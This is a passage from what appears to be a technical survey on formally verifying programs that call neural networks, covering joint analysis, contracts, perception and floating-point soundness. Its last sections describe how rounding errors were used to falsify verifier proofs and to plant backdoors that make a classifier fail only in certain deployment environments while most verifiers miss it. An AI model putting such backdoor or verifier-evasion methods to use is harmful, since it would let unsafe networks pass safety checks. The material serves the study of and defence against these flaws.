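| Ring (45 × 50) | Eran | 485 | 71 | 18 min 18 s |

Christakis and colleagues call the two analysers comparable. They are comparable at proving that the program reaches a goal, but Eran did better on every map at proving that it avoids a crash. On the ring map, Eran ruled out a crash from 556 cells (485 + 71), against 505 for DeepSymbol. Neither was consistently faster. Each can prove things the other misses, so the researchers suggest running both and combining the results.

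Fewer cells could be proved as noise was added by shrinking the noise-free zone around obstacles to two cells and then to one. A different kind of noise had a larger effect. It lets the network choose any acceleration whose confidence might exceed 0.25, instead of always the one with the highest confidence. With this noise, the number of cells proved to reach a goal using DeepSymbol was 170 on the small map, 109 on the big one and 195 on the ring. Using Eran, it was 181, 131 and 203.

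The results also depended on how well the network was trained. The researchers compared good networks, which earned over 70% of the maximum reward in test runs, with moderate ones (about 50%) and poor ones (about 30%). The analysis proved fewer cells safe as the networks got worse. A useful analysis should do this, since poorly trained networks really do crash. But when a cell is unproved, the user can't tell whether the network is at fault or the analysis is too coarse. The one exception to this trend was the big map, where the analysis ruled out crashes more often for the poor network than for the moderate one. The researchers suspect that training penalises a crash more than getting stuck, so a network learns to avoid walls before it learns to reach the goal.

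The last group of variants added a safeguard to the program. Before moving, it simulates one or three further steps with the network's predictions, and reverses the acceleration if the simulation shows a crash. Calling the network several times per move complicates the code. With a moderate network on the small map, the average time per cell rose from about 28 minutes without the safeguard to 72 minutes with one step of lookahead and 107 with three. The analysis proved some cells that it could not prove without the safeguard, though it lost a few when the lookahead went from one step to three. Analysing the network took 45% of the time without lookahead but only 11% with three steps, so the surrounding code had become the bottleneck.

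### One start cell at a time

The researchers got these results by analyzing each start cell separately. At the average time per cell, the 455 proved cells on the big map alone took over 140 hours of processor time. The whole map finished in under four hours because the cells ran in parallel on a 48-core machine.

Each proof therefore covers only vehicles that start in its cell. A vehicle that passes through a proved cell in some other state may still be unsafe. A cell without a proof can even be surrounded by proved cells, because vehicles from the neighbouring cells may never enter it, or may enter it only at a safe speed, whereas a vehicle that starts there has a different speed.

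A few hundred start cells are manageable. If a program could also start with any of ten speeds, it would need ten times as many analyses. If the start position were a real number, the analyser could not cover the positions one at a time. It would have to begin with a range of positions, so the sets would be larger from the first step. Christakis and colleagues do not report how much precision the analysis would lose. The car has only one start state, but its loop has no step limit.

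### Treating the network as ordinary code

Another way to analyse both parts together is to translate the network into C and give everything to a conventional software verifier. Free tools such as onnx2c and keras2c do the translation. The resulting code is long but simple, consisting of multiplications, additions and comparisons. A single tool analyses the whole program, so there is no need to pass sets between analysers. It also checks the arithmetic the computer actually performs, including rounding.

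Rounding can break properties that hold in exact arithmetic. SoftSign, a function that some networks use between layers, divides x by 1 + |x| and should never decrease as x increases. In the usual 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 when x is about 15.000003.

*NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) tested how well six verifiers handle such code, using a benchmark of 32 networks and 607 properties. All six gave many wrong answers relative to right ones. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger version with 912 short C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each program picks an arbitrary input that satisfies a precondition, runs the code, and signals an error if the postcondition fails. The correct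 verdict is known for every program, with 450 properties that hold and 462 that do not.

Manino and colleagues ran eight verifiers for up to 15 minutes per program. On average, a verifier gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest. ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help develop but ran unmodified, produced the most proofs, 76 of the possible 450, and gave no wrong verdicts. CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371, but 305 of these were reports of violations, and it reported another 121 violations that do not exist.

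For safety, the type of error matters more than the number of errors, because a false alarm wastes a few hours of someone's time, while a false proof may lead people to deploy an unsafe program. PeSCo was the only one of the eight tools to produce false proofs, and 10 of its 34 proofs were false.

Many false alarms arose because the tools had no information about how standard functions such as the exponential behave. When the researchers supplied C code for these functions, they eliminated nearly all the wrong verdicts from CBMC and another tool, Pinaka, on programs that use them. But ESBMC reached a verdict on fewer of those programs than before because it had more code to analyse.

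Size was the other obstacle. The average rate of correct verdicts was 42% for single layers with 2 to 10 entries, but below 10% in every category of whole networks. The closest match to Racetrack is a set of 296 properties of control networks with two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons. CBMC settled 80 of them, and the other seven verifiers settled none. Manino and colleagues took these networks from the 2022 network verification competition, so specialised tools could already work with them.

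None of these programs contains a loop that calls the network and acts on its output. The benchmark therefore tests only whether software verifiers can check a contract, which is the network's half of the problem. Racetrack would be much harder. ESBMC is a bounded model checker, which unrolls the loops and passes the resulting formula to a logic solver. Christakis and colleagues describe this technique as intractable for 50 steps of Racetrack.

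Progress since then has been uneven. Developers fixed many wrong verdicts after the first benchmark joined the yearly software verification competition. On the larger benchmark, the 2024 release of ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts. The 2025 release gave 231 correct verdicts and ten wrong ones, and the 2026 release gave 114 correct verdicts and no wrong ones. Manino and colleagues conclude that the tools are not ready to verify whole networks, and they plan to borrow techniques from network verifiers, such as splitting and linear bounds.

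### Training the network against the program

Both methods so far take a finished network and try to prove the program safe. If the proof fails because the network is bad, someone has to retrain it and try again. In *Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution*, Yang and Chaudhuri (2022) bring the analysis into training. Vehicle, the tool in the previous section, also trains towards a specification, but it uses the network's contract, while Yang and Chaudhuri use the assertions of the whole program.

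The difficulty is that training needs a loss that changes smoothly as the weights change, and programs contain branches. They illustrate this with a short example, in which x can be anything from −5 to 5:

```
y = network(x)
if y <= 1:
    z = x + 10
else:
    z = x - 5
assert z <= 1
```

The first branch gives z between 5 and 15, which always violates the assertion, while the second gives z between −10 and 0, which never does. A safe network must therefore always return more than 1. But a small change in the weights usually leaves the program on the same branch and does not change z, so the worst value of z gives no indication of how to adjust the weights during training.

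Yang and Chaudhuri solve this by giving each branch a probability. Suppose the analysis finds that y is between −2 and 2. Three-quarters of this interval is at or below 1, so the unsafe branch gets probability 0.75 and the safe one 0.25. If the loss on a path is the largest amount by which z exceeds 1, it is 14 on the unsafe branch and 0 on the safe one, and the expected loss is 0.75 × 14 = 10.5. Raising the network's outputs shrinks the unsafe share of the interval and lowers the expected loss smoothly.

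For a longer program, the method follows the code with sets of values, as an abstract interpreter does. At each branch, it picks one side at random with these probabilities. The gradient of the expected loss has two parts:

E[∇ loss(path)] + E[loss(path) · ∇ log p(path)]

The first part makes the sampled paths safer. The second makes unsafe paths less likely, and only this part helps in the example, because z does not depend on the network once the program has chosen a branch.

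A low training loss does not prove that a program is safe, because sampling can miss an unlikely unsafe path. Yang and Chaudhuri therefore check the trained program with a separate, sound analysis. It divides the possible starting values into boxes (10,000 in most of their tests), follows each box through the program, and reports the fraction of the resulting paths that it can prove safe. Dividing the starting values is also one answer to the problem of start states, but it can take a lot of computation. For a cart balancing a pole, 20 intervals for each of four variables make 160,000 boxes.

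They tested the method on a thermostat, an aircraft avoiding another aircraft, the cart, and a version of Racetrack in which two vehicles must not hit each other. With as few as 200 training examples, about 80% of paths were provably safe. Training on data alone did not produce safe programs for the last three tasks, and neither did an extended version of DiffAI, an earlier method that trains networks against interval bounds.

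In Racetrack, more data could not have helped those methods. The examples came from a planner that avoided walls but ignored the other vehicle, so a network could not learn from them to keep its distance. Only the program's assertion contained that requirement.

A provable fraction of about 80% does not prove the program safe. The remaining paths may be unsafe, or the interval analysis may be too coarse to settle them. Accuracy on test data can also fall as the provable fraction grows, as it did on one task. Smaller boxes make the analysis more precise, but a small enough box follows only one side of every branch. The branch probabilities are then all 0 or 1, and training gets no signal to move the network from one side to the other.

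The thermostat, aircraft and Racetrack programs had loops of 15 to 20 passes and used networks with between 4,500 and 9,000 parameters. Training took from under an hour to about 13 hours. In much simpler programs without such loops, the same method trained networks with over 2 million parameters in under half a minute.

### Joint analysis or a separate contract?

The main advantage of a joint analysis is that it examines the network only on inputs that the loop can produce, according to the analysis, whereas a contract has to hold over the whole input range that its author chose. Joint analysis is probably the better choice for Racetrack, because a safe acceleration depends on the walls ahead and on what the network will do in later steps, and a contract for a single call can't easily express that.

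For the car, the contract works better than a joint analysis. A person could choose the expression h(x, y) + 2x − y, which captures exactly what matters about the network, and could give the theorem prover an invariant that relates three variables. The resulting proof holds for any number of steps. A joint analysis has to find such relations itself, and it can use only those that both analysers can express.

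A joint analysis has to start again after the network is retrained, whereas a contract could save the work of reanalyzing the code. On Racetrack, with DeepSymbol and well-trained networks, the joint analysis spent between 16% and 37% of its time on the network and the rest on code that retraining does not alter. If a programmer edits the code but keeps the network, a contract saves the work of reanalyzing the network instead.

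Network size is another reason to prefer contracts, though the evidence is old. A joint analysis calls the network analyser on every pass through the loop, so each call must be quick. A contract needs only one check, so that check can run for hours and split the problem into many pieces. Racetrack's networks have fewer than 15,000 parameters. But the network analysis in Eran was DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues had scaled to millions of neurons by 2026. The limit today may therefore be the program analysis, which already took most of the time with DeepSymbol in 2021.

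The two approaches can also be combined. A joint analysis produces one set containing every input the program can pass to the network and another containing every output the network can return. These sets form a contract: if a retrained network also maps the first set into the second, the old invariant still holds without rerunning the program analysis. However, the analyser fitted the output set to the old network, so an equally safe network whose outputs fall outside that set would fail the check.

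## Where does the network's contract come from?

The proof took the car's contract, |h(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25, as given, but we can derive it from the program. The invariant keeps position + velocity + wind strictly between −2 and 2. Sensor errors can use up 0.75 of that margin, so the network's output must deviate from y − 2x by less than 1.25. For readings within 2.75 metres of the centre, no weaker contract is enough, because a deviation of 1.25 or more breaks the invariant for some combination of sensor errors.

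The derivation works backwards from what the rest of the program needs. It was easy here because somebody had already found the invariant and the algebra removed every variable that the network does not receive. Other programs need more systematic methods, and how well these work depends mainly on whether the network does control or perception.

### Contracts from a proved controller

Control engineers often know which actions are safe before anyone trains a network. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) turns this knowledge into a contract. It starts from a control envelope, a controller that permits a range of safe actions and leaves the choice among them open.

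The running example is a car that follows another car driving at constant speed. At each step, the envelope always lets the following car brake at full force. It also lets the car hold its speed if one condition on the gap and the closing speed is true, or choose another acceleration if a second condition is true. Constant braking would be safe but useless, but a network can learn to choose among the permitted actions so that the car also saves energy or keeps up with traffic.

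The method has four steps:

1. Someone proves that the loop stays safe whichever permitted action the controller takes. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with physical processes, and includes an inductive invariant. Engineers can write the proof in the prover KeYmaera X or take one from the literature.
2. A technique called ModelPlex converts the envelope into a formula that relates the values before a decision to the values after it. The formula describes the decisions that the envelope permits.
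3. The invariant becomes the precondition of the network's contract, and the formula becomes its postcondition.
4. A network verifier searches for an input that satisfies the invariant and leads to an output that violates the formula.

If the search proves that no such input exists, the envelope allows every decision the network makes, so the original safety proof covers the network too. Teuber and colleagues prove this. The guarantee has no time limit and includes the car's motion between decisions, which the crosswind model leaves out.

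Contracts obtained this way are often non-linear, like the v²/2B braking condition that Vehicle rejects. Teuber and colleagues' verifier, NCubeV, encloses each curve between straight lines and passes the resulting linear queries to an existing verifier. It then checks any counterexample against the original curves. This check takes little compute because a ReLU network is a single linear function in the region around a counterexample, so the solver does not need to model the individual neurons.

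The networks in the main case study advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each has 270 neurons, and the choice of network depends on the previous advice. Jeannin and colleagues had already published a proved envelope for this problem. Its formulas have so many "and" and "or" branches that a simple expansion could produce 39 trillion queries. NCubeV grouped them by input region and needed about 19,000 queries.

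Teuber and colleagues checked eight networks for encounters with an aircraft in level flight. They proved two safe, in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe, and listing all their counterexample regions (5,259 to 49,428 per network) took 3.7 to 5.5 hours. In one counterexample, the pilot is already following advice to climb when the network's advice changes to descend, and a near collision follows six seconds later. The two safety proofs do not cover the advice "clear of conflict", and both networks had counterexamples when the other aircraft was climbing or descending.

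Another of their experiments shows why a proof is useful. They trained a network to steer an airship in wind, and it performed very well on average. But the verifier found that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail.

The method needs an envelope, and the quality of the contract depends on it. If the envelope forbids some safe actions, a good network may fail the check. But the contract does not depend on any particular network, so engineers can write it before training and keep it when they retrain.

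### Splitting the induction step

Sometimes nobody has proved an envelope, but there is a trained network and a guess at an invariant. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, find a contract for this case automatically. They need to show that if the invariant holds, and the network and then the environment each take a step, the invariant holds again. General logic solvers struggle with this condition because the network is so large, and network verifiers cannot express the environment's step. Zhou and Tripakis therefore split the condition in two by means of a "bridge" between them:

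- **Network:** if the invariant holds in state s and the network returns a, then Bridge(s, a) holds.
- **Environment:** if Bridge(s, a) holds and the environment moves from s to s′ under a, then the invariant holds in s′.

In the terms used so far, the invariant is the contract's precondition and the bridge is its postcondition.

The bridge has to mention the network's input as well as its output. Zhou and Tripakis show this with a counter that should run from 0 to 3 and then return to 0. The network returns −1 to add one and 1 to reset. If we describe only its output, we can say no more than that it is −1 or 1. That would allow −1 when the counter is at 3, and the counter would reach 4. The tank's postcondition concerned x + u instead of u for the same reason.

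The algorithm starts with the whole invariant as a single box of states. A network analyser, AutoLIRPA, computes bounds on the network's outputs for that box. The logic solver Z3 then checks whether every state in the box, combined with every output within the bounds, leads back into the invariant. If so, the box and its bounds become part of the bridge. If every combination leads out of the invariant, the guess was wrong and the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it cuts the box in half along each dimension and repeats the process on each piece.

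The tests used networks that steer a point across a plane to a goal. The invariant is a rectangle with x between 0.25 and 0.95 and y between 0.55 and 0.95. In the noisy version, the environment shortens each move by an unpredictable factor between 0.5 and 1. The table compares the split condition with giving the whole condition to Z3, for four of the nine noisy cases.

| Neurons in each of two layers | Whole condition | Split condition | Boxes cut |
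|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 40 s | 0.83 s | 14 |
| 48 | 3,002 s | 0.42 s | 8 |
| 56 | over 1 hour | 0.46 s | 9 |
| 1,024 | over 1 hour | 5.23 s | 102 |

The algorithm proved the invariant in all nine noisy cases. Without noise, it proved the invariant in eight cases and showed in about two seconds that the ninth network could leave the rectangle.

The largest of these networks has 2,048 neurons, compared with 270 in each aircraft network, but the problem is easier because the state has only two variables and time advances in discrete steps. Cutting a box in half along each dimension gives four pieces with two variables, but would give 64 with six. The implementation also requires an invariant made of boxes, so it can't handle the car, whose invariant limits the sum position + velocity + wind but doesn't limit velocity or wind individually.

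Someone must still supply the invariant, and Zhou and Tripakis leave finding it automatically to future work. The resulting contract is a list of boxes with output bounds (307 boxes in the largest noisy case). It is fitted to one network and would be a poor specification for training the next one. But the algorithm takes only seconds, so it can derive a new contract after retraining.

### Why perception is harder than control

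In all the contracts so far, the inputs and outputs are numbers that the program stores. The car's program stores x and y, and a verifier can cover every permitted pair. Now suppose a camera and a second network replace the car's position sensor. The proof relied on each sensor reading being within 0.25 metres of the car's position, so the second network's contract is that, for every image the camera can take from position p, the network must return a number between p − 0.25 and p + 0.25.

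The program's half of the proof hardly changes. If each reading can be off by up to e metres and the steering network misses by less than c, the car stays on the road as long as 3e + c is at most 2. With c = 1.25, this gives e = 0.25, as before. A more accurate steering network with c = 0.5 would allow camera errors of up to 0.5 metres, but its contract would then have to cover readings out to 3.5 metres.

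The network's half is much harder. The postcondition mentions p, the car's true position, and the program calls the network because it does not have p. It therefore cannot check the network's answer against the true value.

The precondition is a problem too, because no formula describes the images that the camera can take from p. They depend on the light, the weather, the state of the road and the camera itself. A verifier could instead let every pixel take any value. This would include all real images, but nearly all the images in that set are noise. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) reports that verification on this basis always produces counterexamples, and that experts reject them because nothing like them occurs in practice.

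### Working out what the controller can tolerate

We can still derive the contract from the program, even if we cannot prove that the network meets it. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) divides the system into two parts. One contains the controller and the vehicle's motion, and the other, the perception system, contains the camera and the network. The paper uses only the first part to compute the weakest assumption about the second, meaning one that every safe perception system satisfies and every unsafe one violates.

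The case study is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that takes a picture of an airport taxiway and returns the plane's distance from the centre line and its heading. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. In the simplest model, the position is left, centre or right, and the heading is left, straight or right. The network can therefore return nine estimates, and for each one the controller steers the plane straight, left or right.

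The computation goes as follows:

1. Combine the models of the controller and the plane, and add an error state that the plane enters when it breaks a safety rule. Let the network return any estimate at any time.
2. Work backwards from the error state. If the plane can get from some state to an error before the next estimate arrives, that state also counts as an error, because no estimate could prevent it.
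3. Merge states that an observer could not tell apart. A merged state counts as an error if any of its members does.
4. Forbid every estimate that leads to an error. Sequences that the system can never produce remain unrestricted.

For example, suppose the plane is on the right of the taxiway and heading further right. The assumption permits three of the nine estimates: the correct one and two wrong ones, "right and straight" and "centre and heading right". The controller turns left in response to all three, so the two wrong estimates do no harm.

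This is a much weaker requirement than accuracy, and the difference matters for a real network. In one set of measurements, TaxiNet classified planes in the left third of the taxiway as being in the centre 68% of the time. But if such a plane is heading left and the network identifies the heading correctly, the controller still correctly turns right. Păsăreanu and colleagues say that their industry partner uses such requirements to work out what the network has to do.

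A monitor in the plane cannot use this version of the assumption, because it refers to the true position. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore computed a second version that refers only to the estimates. For a model with 99 states, this version has 7, which is small enough to run as a monitor. When they divided the position into 101 ranges instead of three, the model grew to 92,709 states but the assumption grew to only 301. The computation took 82 seconds.

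The second version depends on the model's simplifying assumption that each command moves the plane to exactly one new state, so a monitor that knows the commands can work out where the plane is. With gusts of wind, the same commands could lead to several places, and the monitor would have to forbid any estimate that was dangerous in at least one of them. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that for some systems, no assumption about the estimates alone is enough.

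They consider it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet meets the assumption, so the monitor keeps the plane safe by aborting the run when the network returns a forbidden estimate. They measured the network's errors on 11,108 images and used them to calculate the probability of an abort. It approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. Stopping is acceptable on a taxiway, but a plane that is about to land needs a different fallback.

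### Perception contracts

TaxiNet's assumption describes what the controller can tolerate, whatever the network does. A perception contract also takes account of the errors that the network really makes. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) developed the method in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*. The contract is a function M that assigns a set of possible outputs, M(s), to each true state s. It has to meet two conditions:

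- In every state s that the invariant allows, and in every environment under consideration, the network's output lies in M(s).
- The loop preserves its invariant whichever value from M(s) the controller receives.

For the car with a camera, M(p) is the interval from p − 0.25 to p + 0.25. In general, the set can be wider in some states than in others, which helps when a network is less accurate where accuracy matters less.

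M(s) has to be large enough to contain the network's errors but small enough for the controller to cope with them. If no M meets both conditions, the engineers can exclude some environments, such as driving at night, and try again. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) use a version of the method to find the lighting and other conditions in which a camera-guided landing system works. They replace the invariant with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases as the aircraft approaches its intended path. The contract then shows that the aircraft converges on the path, which an invariant can't show.

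The second condition concerns only conventional code and physics, so it can be proved. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) cites earlier work that used such contracts to prove that a car stays in its lane. But the evidence for the first condition comes from data. Astorga and colleagues built contracts for a lane-tracking electric vehicle and a farm robot that follows crop rows. They report that the contracts generalised well to test images collected while the systems ran. This is good evidence about similar images, but it doesn't prove that the condition holds for every image the camera could take.

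*Learning-based Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) learns the network's error from data and includes the uncertainty in the contract, which returns a set that contains the true value with high probability. The paper applies this method to the vision system of a quadcopter. Its contract also runs in the opposite direction, from what the system observes to where it might be. A running program needs this direction because it has the reading but not the true state. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* obtains a similar set by inverting M, which means collecting all the states in which the contract would allow the current reading. For instance, if the car's camera network returns 1 and the contract holds, the car must be between 0.75 and 1.25 metres from the centre.

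### Using a network to describe the images

A perception contract relies on sampled images instead of a description of them. But some requirements are about the content of the image, such as "if the road bends right, do not steer left". Checking that requirement takes a mathematical description of the images that show a road bending right. Cheng and colleagues train a small network to supply this description.

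This network, called an input property characterizer, takes as input the neuron values in one of the last layers of the network under verification, rather than the image itself. People train it on images they have labelled as "bends right" or not. The verifier then searches for neuron values in that layer for which the characterizer outputs "bends right" and the remaining layers output a left turn. If none exist, the requirement holds for every image that the characterizer classifies as a right bend. The verifier doesn't have to analyse the millions of pixels or the many earlier layers.

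Allowing any neuron values would produce false alarms, because many combinations never occur. Cheng and colleagues first consider computing a sound enclosure of the possible values, which may be too loose to prove anything. As a practical alternative, they record the values for all the training images and verify only within the recorded range. If one neuron's values ran from −0.1 to 0.6 in training, the proof covers only that interval. A monitor then warns the driver or the system whenever a new image produces a value outside that range. In their experiments, separate ranges for each neuron were often too loose, so they also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons.

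Cheng and colleagues applied the method to a network developed by Audi that computes the next point for a car to drive to, using data from a stretch of the German A9 motorway. Under these assumptions, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on in that situation, and they suspect that the fault lies in the network. For some other properties, such as whether there are vehicles in the neighbouring lanes, the characterizer did little better than chance. They explain that a network tends to discard information not needed for its output, so little of it is left in the last layers.

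In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Xie, Kersting and Neider train a separate specification network, g, to recognise stop signs, since nobody can write down a formula for all possible stop signs. They then require the driving network, f, to output "decelerate" whenever g outputs "yes" for the same image. To check this, they convert both networks into constraints and give them to an extended version of Marabou as a single problem.

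A specification network can also restrict the proof to realistic images. One way is to use an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, which it does badly for images unlike its training data. The requirement then applies only to images that the autoencoder reproduces well. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, the counterexamples looked like random noise without this restriction and much more like digits with it, which makes them more useful to whoever has to fix the network.

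Xie and colleagues ran very small experiments, with pictures of German traffic signs shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels and networks that mostly had only a few dozen neurons. One test required a classifier to output a particular type of sign whenever a specification network that detects that type gave a positive result. All the sign classifiers passed, which the researchers attribute to the low resolution of the images. Another possible explanation is that the detectors never gave a positive result, which would make the requirement true for any classifier. The researchers do not report how accurate the detectors were. The digit classifiers failed in every case that the verifier settled.

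### Can a trained network serve as a specification?

People verify neural networks to avoid relying on training alone, but a proof of this kind relies on the training of a second network. If the stop-sign detector misses a faded sign, the requirement places no condition on the driving network for that image, so the proof succeeds even if the car drives past the sign. False alarms do less damage because they make the requirement stricter than intended.

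Cheng and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee that allows for mistakes by their characterizer. They define γ as the probability that an image shows a right bend but the characterizer fails to recognise it. The proof then holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network also behaves safely on any right bends in the training data that the characterizer misses. Using this guarantee requires an estimate of γ from labelled images, and Cheng and colleagues give none for the Audi network. Their monitor does not remove the need for this estimate, because it checks whether the neuron values lie in the recorded range, and the characterizer can be wrong about an image whose values are within that range.

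Xie and colleagues' advice on obtaining specification networks partly answers the objection, though they do not address it directly. They recommend training the specification network on different data from the network under verification, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two do not share systematic errors. They also suggest that researchers and companies could publish specification networks, and that regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply official ones. An official network would settle which specification a manufacturer has to meet, but it could still miss faded signs.

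The approach has a better justification than either paper gives. Detecting a stop sign is simpler than driving, so people can test the detector more thoroughly than the driving network and reuse it for every later version of the car. The proof then lets them trust the driving network as much as they trust the detector. This is worthwhile as long as the detector is more reliable than the driving network.

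The independence of the two networks also matters. Cheng and colleagues' characterizer reads neurons inside the network that it helps to verify. If the early layers do not distinguish a right bend in heavy rain from a straight road, the characterizer cannot either, and the proof is likely to miss exactly the images on which the network fails. Xie and colleagues' separate network avoids this weakness, but the verifier then has to analyse two complete networks from the pixels up. Cheng and colleagues could work with a network from a carmaker because they did not start their analysis at the pixels.

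## What if the contract is proved only for some inputs or for an idealised network?

The car's network must return a value within 1.25 of the ideal correction, y − 2x. If a verifier can prove only that the value stays within 1.25 + ε, the car is guaranteed to stay within 3 + ε metres of the centre for only one step. The next position is a sum of errors, so an extra ε from the network adds at most ε to the total. But a car nearly 3 + ε metres from the centre can produce a reading of nearly 3.25 + ε, and the contract covers readings only up to 3.25, so the network's output on the next call has no proven limit.

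For example, let ε be 0.1. The car is at rest in the centre, there is no wind, and the last two readings were 0.25 and then −0.25, both within the sensor's normal error. The ideal correction is 0.75, but the network returns 2.05. The weakened contract allows this error of 1.3. The wind then shifts by +1, the car moves to 3.05, and the sensor reads 3.3. If the network returns 0 for this reading, the car keeps its velocity and reaches 6.1 metres at the next step, more than 3 metres off the road.

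We can repair the proof by verifying a tighter bound than the program needs. If the verifier proves the bound 1.25 − η, the deployed network can deviate from the verified one by up to η and still stay within 1.25, so the original proof applies unchanged. However, the network must be more accurate to meet the tighter bound.

The tank allows an easier repair, because its assertion permits levels from 0 to 100 and its invariant uses only 45 to 65. Suppose the verifier proves the same postcondition for readings from 40 to 70. Every pass still ends between 45 and 65, which is 5 litres inside the precondition's range at both ends, so slack of up to 5 litres is harmless. Widening the car's precondition to 3.25 + ε would also prevent the runaway, since each new position depends only on the latest errors, but the car could still be up to ε off the road.

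### How much error a program can absorb

Both repairs create a margin. Suppose that with an exact contract, every pass ends at least a distance m inside the invariant. Suppose also that changing the network's output by some amount moves the next state by at most L times that amount. L is called a Lipschitz constant. The invariant then survives slack of ε whenever

L · ε ≤ m.

For the tank, L is 1 and the wider precondition gives m = 5. The car's network output goes straight into the velocity, so L is again 1. The original contract leaves the car's invariant no margin (m = 0), so even a tiny ε breaks the proof. The tighter contract gives m = η. If the program multiplied the network's output by 10 before using it, L would be 10, and a margin of 0.1 would absorb errors of up to only 0.01.

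Some programs have no such constant. If the code turns left when the output is positive and right otherwise, an arbitrarily small error near zero can reverse the turn. The proof then has to show either that the output never comes within ε of zero or that both turns are safe when it does.

Errors can also build up if the proof has no invariant and instead follows an ideal run for a fixed number of steps. Let K be the Lipschitz constant of one whole pass, including the network, so that two states a distance r apart are at most K · r apart after the pass. After k passes, the real run can differ from the ideal one by up to

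L · ε · (1 + K + K² + … + Kᵏ⁻¹).

The sum in brackets never exceeds 10 when K = 0.9, but when K = 1.1 it reaches about 1,164 after the 50 passes of a Racetrack run. An invariant with enough margin avoids this growth because every pass ends back inside the invariant.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Rounding is a common source of slack, and most verifiers ignore it. Deployed programs usually compute the network in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits and rounds after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. For example, the next 32-bit floating-point number after 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) is 2²⁴ + 2, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ has no effect. Evaluated from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ therefore gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1.

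Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such errors to falsify a verifier's proofs. They trained small image classifiers on two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (photographs of objects). The verifier, MIPVerify, is meant to decide exactly whether any small change to an image can alter the network's answer. Their search had three steps:

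1. Darken an image until MIPVerify can only just prove the answer stable.
2. Among the permitted changes to that image, use the verifier to find one that brings the network very close to a different answer.
3. Make tiny random adjustments, with pixel changes of around 10⁻⁷, until rounding tips the deployed network over.

They tried 32 images from each dataset on five implementations of the same network, 320 cases in all, and found a counterexample in 82. The implementation that used a fast method of computing convolutions on graphics processors, known to round less accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82. The most resistant implementation, which also ran on a graphics processor, accounted for 8. A proof about the network therefore held for some implementations but not for others.

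MIPVerify computes in floating point, so it could be partly at fault. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, ruled this out by attacking a certifier that uses exact fractions and has been formally proved correct. The certifier accepts an image if the winning class's score exceeds every other class's score by more than a Lipschitz constant times the size of the permitted change. This constant overestimates the network's sensitivity, and the excess might seem enough to absorb any rounding error.

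Murray found counterexamples anyway, but for normally trained networks they involved input changes of between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter. At the standard size of change, a search of the certified test images found none. He then altered the MNIST network by adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. But 32-bit numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so the rounding errors grew about a million times larger. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false, because a permitted change to the image altered the network's answer. The same alteration produced at least 204 false certificates on a dataset of clothing images and 370 on CIFAR10.

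The car's network could have the same flaw. If it added 10 million to its correction and later subtracted the 10 million, 32-bit arithmetic would round the correction to a whole number, an error of up to 0.5. A verifier that assumes exact real arithmetic would not detect this error.

### Networks that behave differently once deployed

Some verifiers account for rounding by widening every interval they compute. According to Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, this usually guarantees only that the interval contains the exact real-number result, so the deployed network's output may fall outside it. For example, suppose a network sums 1, 1 and 2²⁴. A verifier that adds the ones first gets exactly 2²⁴ + 2 without rounding, so its interval contains only that number. A deployed program that starts with 2²⁴ and adds the ones separately rounds back to 2²⁴ each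 time, so its result is outside the interval.

Szász and colleagues turned this into a backdoor. They gave an MNIST classifier an extra neuron that computes a sum like the one above and makes the classifier answer wrongly if the result reveals a particular precision or order of addition. The network had 98.11% accuracy in some environments and 0.11% in others. One version failed in PyTorch on a graphics processor when it received images one at a time, but worked when it received them in batches of ten.

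They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test images. A verifier that covered every possible deployment would certify none of these images. Every configuration detected the easiest of the three backdoors based on the order of addition, and four detected the second. None detected the hardest one or the backdoor based on precision. The hardest backdoor never activated in the eight environments they tried, so the failure to detect it shows a gap in the verifiers' guarantee rather than an attack that worked in practice.

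These results matter most for a network obtained from someone else. An engineer who trains the car's network in the usual way has little reason to expect huge constants that cancel, and a margin η of a centimetre would probably be far more than enough, but this is not proved. Jia and Rinard reject the shortcut of verifying a network for changes of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because the real error may be much larger than the gap between the two.

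### Closing the arithmetic gap

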